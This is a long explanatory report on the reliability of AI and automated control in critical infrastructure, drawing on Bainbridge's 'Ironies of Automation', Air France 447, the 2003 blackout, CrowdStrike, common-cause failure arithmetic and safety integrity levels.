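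CISA and its partners advise against letting a language model make safety decisions, and none of these experiments did so. An agent's reports can still affect safety when people rely on them. If an agent makes ten factual claims an hour and 4% are unsupported, the lowest rate in Joo and Kim's live runs, operators will read about ten unsupported claims a day among 230 supported ones.

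## Human operators as the backup

Owners who put AI in a control loop usually keep a person who can overrule it. To prevent an accident, that person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, all before the process becomes dangerous. The US nuclear regulator's method for analysing operator errors divides the task in nearly the same way (*NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong et al., 2026). If an operator gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all four go right only about 81% of the time.

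### The time a process allows

In a power station, steam pushes a turbine round and the generator's electrical load holds its speed down. Suppose the generator suddenly loses its load and a faulty controller leaves the steam valves open. If the spinning shaft stores as much energy as the turbine delivers in 5 seconds, its speed after t seconds is:

speed = normal speed × √(1 + t ÷ 5)

The shaft reaches 120% of its normal speed, where blades could start to break off, after 2.2 seconds.

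A reservoir is at the other extreme. If its surface is 100,000 m² and inflow exceeds outflow by 0.5 m³ per second, the water rises 1.8 cm an hour. Water that starts 1 m below the top of the dam takes about 56 hours to reach it.

Human response times also vary widely. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS command within about three seconds, but one Lion Air crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The table applies both times to three processes and also covers a fault that nobody notices until the next shift.

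| Process | Time until damage | Response after 3 seconds | After 3 min 40 s | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine without load | 2.2 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Tank with its inlet fully open | 11 minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| Reservoir | 56 hours | In time | In time | In time |

Some failures, such as those in a turbine, develop too quickly for a person to respond, however well trained. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly hold that where people can't check an AI's output in time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has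 to limit the damage.

Operators have plenty of time to respond to a problem with the reservoir, but only if they notice it. Seven shifts pass in 56 hours, and if the screen shows a wrong estimate of the level, all seven may think it is normal. The warning from CISA and its partners that problems can escalate before operators notice therefore applies to slow processes as well as fast ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

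Bainbridge's paper is mostly about process plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little on it changes. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

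Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching the system run, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator then has a hard time telling whether the process is behaving strangely because of the fault or because of clumsy corrections. The operator also needs more skill than before, because the automatic system handles the usual situations and leaves only the unusual ones.

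Operators who only monitor an automatic controller also know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. A learned controller that works well for years would be one of these systems.

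She bases her argument on earlier studies and doesn't measure how often operators fail. She also assumes that the operator's main job is to take over. She acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. But an owner who buys AI to reduce operators' workload probably takes some of that practice away.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

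| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot on the right takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left display shows the correct speed again, with the aircraft above 37,000 feet |
| 46 s | A stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds; the copilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose |
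| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft had no learned component, and its computers correctly detected that the measured speeds disagreed, the kind of comparison MCAS lacked. The autopilot then switched off and left the pilots to fly, so the accident shows what can happen when automation detects its own limits and relies on people.

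The copilots noticed within seconds that the airspeed readings were lost, but they never diagnosed the problem correctly. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and nobody mentioned the stall warning. The aircraft needed its nose down to recover. The BEA thinks the copilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, partly because of the noise and shaking.

The cockpit displays and alerts made the fault harder to diagnose. The display listed the consequences of the fault, such as the autopilot switching off, but no message identified the rejected speed measurements. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, and at one point they indicated a climb.

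The stall warning became misleading later in the descent. The computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning again.

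Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the accident, but neither had trained for that procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. Over the same six months, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours and 16 landings. He probably spent most of those hours watching an autopilot, and Bainbridge doubted that this kind of experience would prepare anyone to take over.

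One crash can't show how often pilots fail this way. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions without straying far from their flight path, but BEA found that crews had repeatedly not applied the procedure and tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Because those flights ended safely, Air France, Airbus and the regulators considered the risk under control. The crews had coped, but not in the way assumed in the safety analysis, so their good record was weak evidence that the planned response worked.

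BEA also concluded that the steps of the response can fail together. Designers had expected pilots to stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but once the copilots lost control of the flight path, they could no longer understand the fault. The 81% estimate above is therefore unreliable, because it treats the steps as independent.

### Too much trust and too little

Operators supervising AI have to decide when to believe it. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and compare a doubtful gauge with another. The nuclear regulators contrast this with AI systems that reveal little about how they turn inputs into outputs. Operators who distrust such a system may second-guess everything it does, while those who trust it completely may stop checking it and no longer serve as a backup. Accepting automated output without enough scrutiny is called automation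 bias.

A calculation shows why sensible operators may gradually start deferring to the AI. Suppose an AI recommends whether to open or close a valve and is wrong 1% of the time, while the operator, judging alone, is wrong 5% of the time. If the AI's errors and the operator's are independent, then out of 10,000 decisions the operator will correctly disagree with the AI about 95 times and wrongly disagree about 495 times.

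| What the operator does after a disagreement | Wrong actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows their own judgement | 500 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 |
| Settles it with a reliable independent instrument | 5 |

Without another instrument, the operator is right most often by always deferring to the AI, but then catches none of its errors. The operator would learn to do this from experience, because the AI is right in 84% of disagreements. The calculation ignores how serious each error is, and always deferring is dangerous if the AI's rare errors are much more serious than the operator's. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty with conventional computers. If an owner installs a computer because its decisions are better than a person's, that person has no good basis for rejecting them.

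Too little trust in the computer can also worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system did worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Xiao and colleagues propose software that supervises both the human and the AI in a nuclear control room, and they tested it on a control room simulator. The software simulates the operator's thinking, estimates the probability of a mistake and requires human approval when the risk passes a threshold. This could identify a confusing screen before it causes an error. But if the estimated risk is high because the operator is overloaded, a request for approval gives that operator one more decision.

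### Running a plant by hand

People can take over from AI only if they can still run the plant without it. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need during a failure or outage. They also warn that staff may misinterpret the AI's output or lack the expertise to repair the system.

In the ninth annual survey of industrial control security by SANS (2026), a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited this figure in a report of 17 November, as The IT Nerd (2026) describes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

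Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. 15% said yes, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said no.

The survey covers a harder situation than losing only the AI, because a plant that switches off its AI normally keeps its PLCs, operator screens and alarms. The result therefore doesn't mean that 85% of plants would fail without AI. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* describes them as IT and security professionals. If the second description is right, some of the 40% may not know what their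 plant's operators can do.

Still, the uncertainty is worrying because someone has to know before an emergency. All the security leaders in a smaller SANS sample expected their plants to survive a full compromise of office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet they said only 58% of their practice exercises required plant managers, engineers and operators to take part. Among the practitioners, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. This resembles Bainbridge's concern about plants that depend on the skills of an older generation.

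### Practice, instruments and handover rules

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but practising fast reactions requires a realistic one. For the tank, staff could switch off the overnight optimiser once a month and choose the setpoint themselves, with the trip still active.

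Practice works less well for faults that nobody has foreseen, because a trainer can't simulate them. Bainbridge therefore recommended training operators in general strategies instead of specific responses for extreme situations. The Air France crash suggests that some exercises should also come as a surprise. Among SANS respondents who tested their recovery plans at least yearly and fully integrated their control systems into those plans, 46% expected to restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and organisations that test more may also be better run in other ways.

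Independent instruments help operators notice errors and settle disagreements. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. For the tank, an operator could compare the camera-based estimate with the reading from a float gauge.

Handover rules should specify in advance who takes control, when and how. The nuclear regulators ask how the operator or the AI will recognise that a person needs to intervene, and when control can return to the AI afterwards. They also want training to cover handovers in both directions. Bainbridge added that automatic systems should fail obviously, so that operators don't have to infer a failure from small signs.

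If the camera's estimate of the tank's level differs from the float gauge by more than 10 cm, the controller could set the inflow to 0.02 m³ per second, sound an alarm and display both readings. The level then stays constant while the operator investigates, as long as the outflow stays the same. An aircraft in flight can't pause like this, so its pilots need a response they have practised until it is automatic.

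Such rules also require the owner to know what the AI controls. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) describes another SANS survey, in which 26% of working AI deployments in industrial plants could send data or commands to control systems. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, recommends that a person sign off on safety-related changes. That step gives the operator time to think, but the approval is worth little if the only evidence on the screen comes from the AI that proposed the change.

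## How one fault spreads through critical infrastructure

An error in a tank's controller can flood one site. It can cause trouble across a region only if its effects spread through physical connections between sites, or if many sites have the same fault and encounter the conditions that trigger it. Disconnecting two sites stops a disturbance from passing between them, but doesn't remove a fault they share.

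### Tight coupling

In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack to absorb it. Water networks have some slack because they store water. A tank can keep supplying customers for 25 minutes after its inlet closes, and a large reservoir can last for days. An electricity grid stores far less energy relative to demand, and when a line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines almost instantly.

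Suppose three identical lines together carry 900 MW to a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW. If one line disconnects, the other two have to carry 450 MW each. Protective equipment disconnects one of them, the last line can't carry 900 MW alone, and the whole city loses power even though two of the lines are undamaged. Cutting 100 MW of demand after the first loss would have kept the other 800 MW supplied, but only if someone had known about the loss and acted before the second line disconnected.

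Grid operators try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line or generator. After each loss, they have to check whether the grid could survive another, so they need accurate information about what is still in service.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada that was home to about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional body, MISO, oversaw its reliability. The investigators attributed none of the failures to AI.

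| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's main monitoring software stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator in northern Ohio trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:41 | The server running it fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy starts to lose major lines that touch overgrown trees |
| 15:46 | Cutting 1,500 MW of demand might still prevent the blackout, or it may be too late |
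| 16:06 | An overloaded line disconnects and starts the cascade |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are offline |

MISO's state estimator, software that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture, failed because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on, then went to lunch. When MISO restarted them, the software failed again because the model showed a second disconnected line as in service. It was not fully working again until two minutes before the cascade.

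FirstEnergy's alarm software froze without alerting the operators. For more than an hour nobody in the control room realised, and the operators relied on outdated information to discount phone calls about lines in trouble. The IT staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, although the alarm software was still frozen.

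The backup server could have helped with a broken computer, but it took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

Protective equipment then helped spread the blackout. Relays on the lines measured high current and low voltage, which normally indicate a short circuit, and disconnected lines that were only overloaded. Each disconnection protected one line and pushed its power onto others. Disconnected is usually the safe state for a line or generator, but a grid collapses when hundreds of them disconnect within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, so FirstEnergy's operators could have helped only in the hour before it, when they didn't know they needed to act.

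NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, objected to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, such as those responsible for trimming the trees. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the software failures also mattered because they removed the warning that might have led someone to cut demand in time. The state estimator and the alarm software contributed to the blackout without operating any switches, and a learned component that only estimates or alerts could do the same.

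### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts, can greatly reduce the benefit of a backup. Suppose a plant has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail on one demand in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, or β. With p as the failure probability of one channel:

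probability that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The second is less than one in a million. Because the channels share a tenth of their failures, a double failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. A third channel with the same shared cause would barely improve the result, because it would reduce only the second term.

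A β of 10% is realistic and may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so the averages may not fit a particular plant. Causes of these failures included the equipment's design, its surroundings and how staff maintained it.

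| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | β | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0% | Once in 1,000,000 |
| The example above | 10% | Once in about 10,000 |
| Gas detectors, using the value from Hauge and colleagues | 15% | Once in about 6,600 |
| Two copies of one model with the same input | 100% | Once in 1,000 |

The last row assumes that every failure comes from the model itself, so the second copy adds no protection. If each copy has its own camera, β may fall somewhat below 100%, because the images differ slightly.

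Copies of a model at different sites receive different inputs, so they usually fail at different times. A region might have 200 waterworks that run the same model, each with one failure in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, one waterworks fails about every five days, and five or more fail on the same day less than once in a thousand years. If the only trigger is a rare weather pattern that reaches the whole region, all 200 fail on the same day, once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and each waterworks' own records would look the same. But if the region has repair crews for only three sites, it can handle the scattered failures but not the simultaneous ones.

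A single fault can also affect many systems that run deterministic software, because every copy carries the same bug. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by all identical copies. The established defence is design diversity, which means building redundant channels in different ways.

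### Why different programs still fail together

Using separately written software protects against shared faults less than one might expect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs did not fail independently. One explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee, is that separate teams tend to find the same cases difficult.

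Suppose two teams work separately, and each writes a program that fails in 1% of situations. If all situations are equally difficult, both programs fail in 1 situation out of 10,000. But if all the failures fall in the hardest tenth of situations, each program fails in 10% of those, and both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all situations, or 1 in 1,000.

In one later experiment, better training and stable specifications greatly reduced the number of shared failures. If teams use different methods, and the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, their systems may fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. The tank's float and camera can complement each other in this way.

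In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could supply this diversity cheaply. They had 14 models write programs for three small mathematical problems in up to four programming languages, then paired the programs so that a pair failed only if both programs failed the same test. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, but the size of the gain depended on the problem, the language and the models' settings. Almeida and colleagues conclude that language models don't eliminate correlated failures. Their tasks were short and exactly specified. Plant software probably leaves more room for shared mistakes, because every team starts from the same incomplete description of the plant.

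Asking several language models to vote has a similar limit. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which a majority answer could be no more accurate than a single one, and could amplify a misconception the models shared. An owner who has three companies' models approve each setpoint shouldn't multiply their error rates to estimate the chance that all three are wrong, since the models may have learned from much of the same text.

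### The CrowdStrike update

An update can put the same fault on millions of computers within hours. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services, and Delta alone reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights.

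CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. In February the company had added a template for detecting a new type of attack. The template defined 21 input fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every file based on the template accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

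CrowdStrike's validation software approved the file because, like the file, it expected 21 inputs. The automated tests all used files that accepted anything in the 21st field. So the checks relied on the same mistaken assumption as the file. The company also sent the file out without a staged rollout. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

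The product also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them. Once its engineers knew the cause, they could check every other template for the same mismatch and add a simple test to prevent it. A fault in a learned model is harder to search for this way because no single number is wrong. Staged rollouts would also catch fewer such faults. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers soon after they received it, whereas a model with a gap in its winter data could pass a month-long trial in May and then fail everywhere in January.

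Public Power Current collected statements from six US electricity grid operators that day, and all reported normal or unaffected grid operations, though some internal systems at ISO New England had failed. A commentator for Energy Central attributes the grid's normal operation to utilities not allowing automatic updates on grid control systems and having to test changes first. This is plausible, but the operators didn't give a reason in their statements, and some control systems may not have run the software.

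### One trigger, many machines

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected many copies of a learned system at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

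Requesting help is sensible for one uncertain car, but all the cars rely on the same staff. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5, no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a car that joins it waits 15 minutes. A plan for people to take over from AI at many plants should therefore allow for all the plants needing them at once.

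Ordinary equipment can also respond to a fault at the same time. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* describes a fault on a single transmission line, after which customers' equipment simultaneously disconnected about 1,500 MW of voltage-sensitive demand, the kind that data centres create. The protection at each site probably worked correctly, but grid operators had not anticipated losing this demand.

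### What AI does in grid and water operations

The grid operators' own documents describe modest uses of AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give human operators real-time insights and recommendations. PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, described its work as exploratory and expected the technology to take time to reach its potential. Both documents are more than a year old, so practice may have changed.

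Operators use demand forecasts to schedule many power stations, so a forecast error can matter a good deal. On a grid with 60,000 MW of demand, a forecast that is 3% too low leaves a shortfall of 1,800 MW, about three times the output of the generator that tripped in Ohio in 2003. Operators keep reserves for such errors, so the shortfall becomes dangerous mainly if something else has already used them up.

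Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. He heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants, so concern about this trend could benefit his business. But his account fits the SANS survey in which about a quarter of working AI deployments could send data or commands to control systems.

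It is harder to tell how much control AI has in waterworks. CISA and its partners list AI uses for infrastructure in general, and Lee doesn't mention water.

### The record of failures and Gartner's forecast

Neither Lee nor the consultancy Gartner, which has published a prominent warning on the subject, names a power cut, water failure or plant shutdown that AI in a control loop has caused. Both would have had good reason to mention one. The Uber and Cruise crashes show that learned software in a control loop can contribute to serious harm, but each involved only one car. Waymo's taxis worsened a disruption, but a power cut had started it.

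The lack of a named case is only weak evidence of safety. If AI mostly advises operators, it has had few chances to cause a regional failure directly. Some failures may also go unrecognised. Lee reports that too many industrial organisations can't determine what happened after an incident. An investigator who finds a wrong setpoint in the records may not be able to tell whether a person, a rule or a model chose it.

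Gartner (2026) predicted on 12 February that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be something like "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". The announcement gives no probability or method, and it doesn't define how much has to stop working, so it is unclear whether losing one regional service for a few hours would count.

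Gartner gives one detailed example, in which a model that balances a power network mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. This could happen only if the model could disconnect customers without approval, no independent check stopped it, and the error affected a large area at once. All of this is possible, and the 2003 blackout shows how quickly a failure can spread across a large area. But Gartner assumes that modern power networks already rely on AI for real-time balancing, which goes well beyond the forecasts and recommendations that ERCOT describes.

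A misplaced decimal or a bad update script can also bring down ordinary software, as CrowdStrike's missing field did. Gartner argues that AI poses a special danger because even developers can't always predict how a small configuration change will affect a complex model. That unpredictability is a good reason to test each change in a realistic simulation and to be able to reverse it, as Gartner recommends. It makes the danger credible but doesn't support predicting a national shutdown by 2028, which seems unlikely unless operators give AI much more direct control than ERCOT and PJM have described.

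Gartner's main remedy is an override, or "kill-switch", that only authorised operators can use. This would help if a model were slowly filling a reservoir towards overflowing. In a grid cascade, operators would have to use it before the first few lines disconnected, when FirstEnergy's operators did not yet know that anything was wrong. Switching off a model shared by 200 waterworks would also change how all of them are controlled at once, so each needs a simpler controller that can take over immediately.

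## How much reliability is needed and what testing can show

A learned controller that has run for a year without an accident might fail dangerously once in ten years or once in ten thousand. At a plant that could kill people, once in ten years is usually far too often, while once in ten thousand may be acceptable, but a year of operation is too short to show which rate is the true one. Engineers therefore set a numerical limit on the rate of dangerous failures first, and then work out how much evidence would show that a system meets it.

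### Safety integrity levels

The standard IEC 61508 sets such limits through four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives two scales, one for functions that seldom have to act and one for functions that act often or all the time.

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
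|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A SIL applies to one safety function, such as closing the tank's second valve at 4.5 m. Suppose the tank's controller lets the water reach that height once in five years, so the per-demand scale applies to this trip. If the trip fails once in 200 demands, it is in SIL 2, and the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Without the trip, the controller would have to prevent an overflow in every cycle, so the per-hour scale would apply, as it does to many railway signalling systems.

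The two scales roughly match at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 100 demands fails once in 100 years, or 876,000 hours, which is close to the SIL 2 limit of one failure in a million hours.

According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many signalling functions meet it. Civil aviation is stricter and allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They consider the limit reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

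The calculated figures leave out some kinds of failure and rely on uncertain data. Lundteigen gives this as one reason each level also comes with rules for how engineers design and check a system.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system has λ dangerous failures per hour on average, and the rate doesn't change. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate λ would pass it only 5% of the time:

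e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Limit to show, per hour | Hours without a failure | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 1 million (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
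| 1 in 1 billion (aircraft) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The times for 1,000 copies are optimistic. A thousand controllers that run for 13 days in June accumulate 34 years of operation, but none of it is in winter.

If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. That figure assumes the engineers don't change the system. If they fix the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking its test starts from zero. The rule is therefore awkward to apply to a controller that its owner retrains every few months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outside supplier may update its model without the owner's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one the owner tested.

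For functions that act on demand, the same reasoning requires 3/p successful demands, where p is the allowed probability of failure. That is 300 for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 4. This makes a trip much easier to test than a controller. With its inlet fully open, the tank fills from 3 m to the float switch in 500 seconds, so 300 fillings take about 42 hours, plus draining time. But the fillings have to resemble real demands, and a valve that has just closed 299 times is less likely to stick than one that has not moved for a year.

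### The 1993 papers and what has changed since

Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing could not show that complex software had a failure rate near one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli gave the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

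Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

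The other shortcut is to run three separately written versions and take the majority output. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but a test of practical length can't establish that they do. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

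Butler and Finelli found one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years on average. The tank's overnight optimiser would be slow enough, but someone would still have to determine the right answer for each of hundreds of millions of test cases.

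Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after seeing a program run without failure. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the program:

probability of no failure in the next t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

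Other evidence adds limited support. If a company's development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, a similar formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next, which isn't enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing plants so that no software needs such extreme reliability. They cited draft guidelines for British nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

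Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid, although cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. For example, 10,000 simulators running at 100 times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. Such a test is only as good as the simulated conditions and the program that judges the results. If a simulator of the tank never produces foam, 3 billion hours without a failure provide no evidence about how the system handles foam.

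The two also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed limit to the reliability anyone can show. The limit differs from case to case, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code while air traffic control involves huge networks of programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. The pessimism of 1993 therefore still applies to complex software with the strictest targets, but much less to a simple trip that needs SIL 1 or 2.

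### A learned sign detector on an aircraft

Some learned components can also meet modest targets. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how to derive the accuracy a neural network needs from a safety target for the aircraft emergency braking system that uses it. While the aircraft taxis, the network checks images from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When it finds one, the system warns the crew and can also apply the brakes, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a failed warning counts as "minor", a grade that allows one failure per 1,000 flight hours.

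Pai divides this allowance with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could cause it. The warning can fail if the cockpit alert malfunctions, other hardware breaks, or the braking controller malfunctions, for instance after the sign detector gives a wrong answer. As is standard in aviation, the tree leaves out programming errors in the conventional software. The detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets an average of two such signs per flight, so the detector may miss one sign in 5,000.

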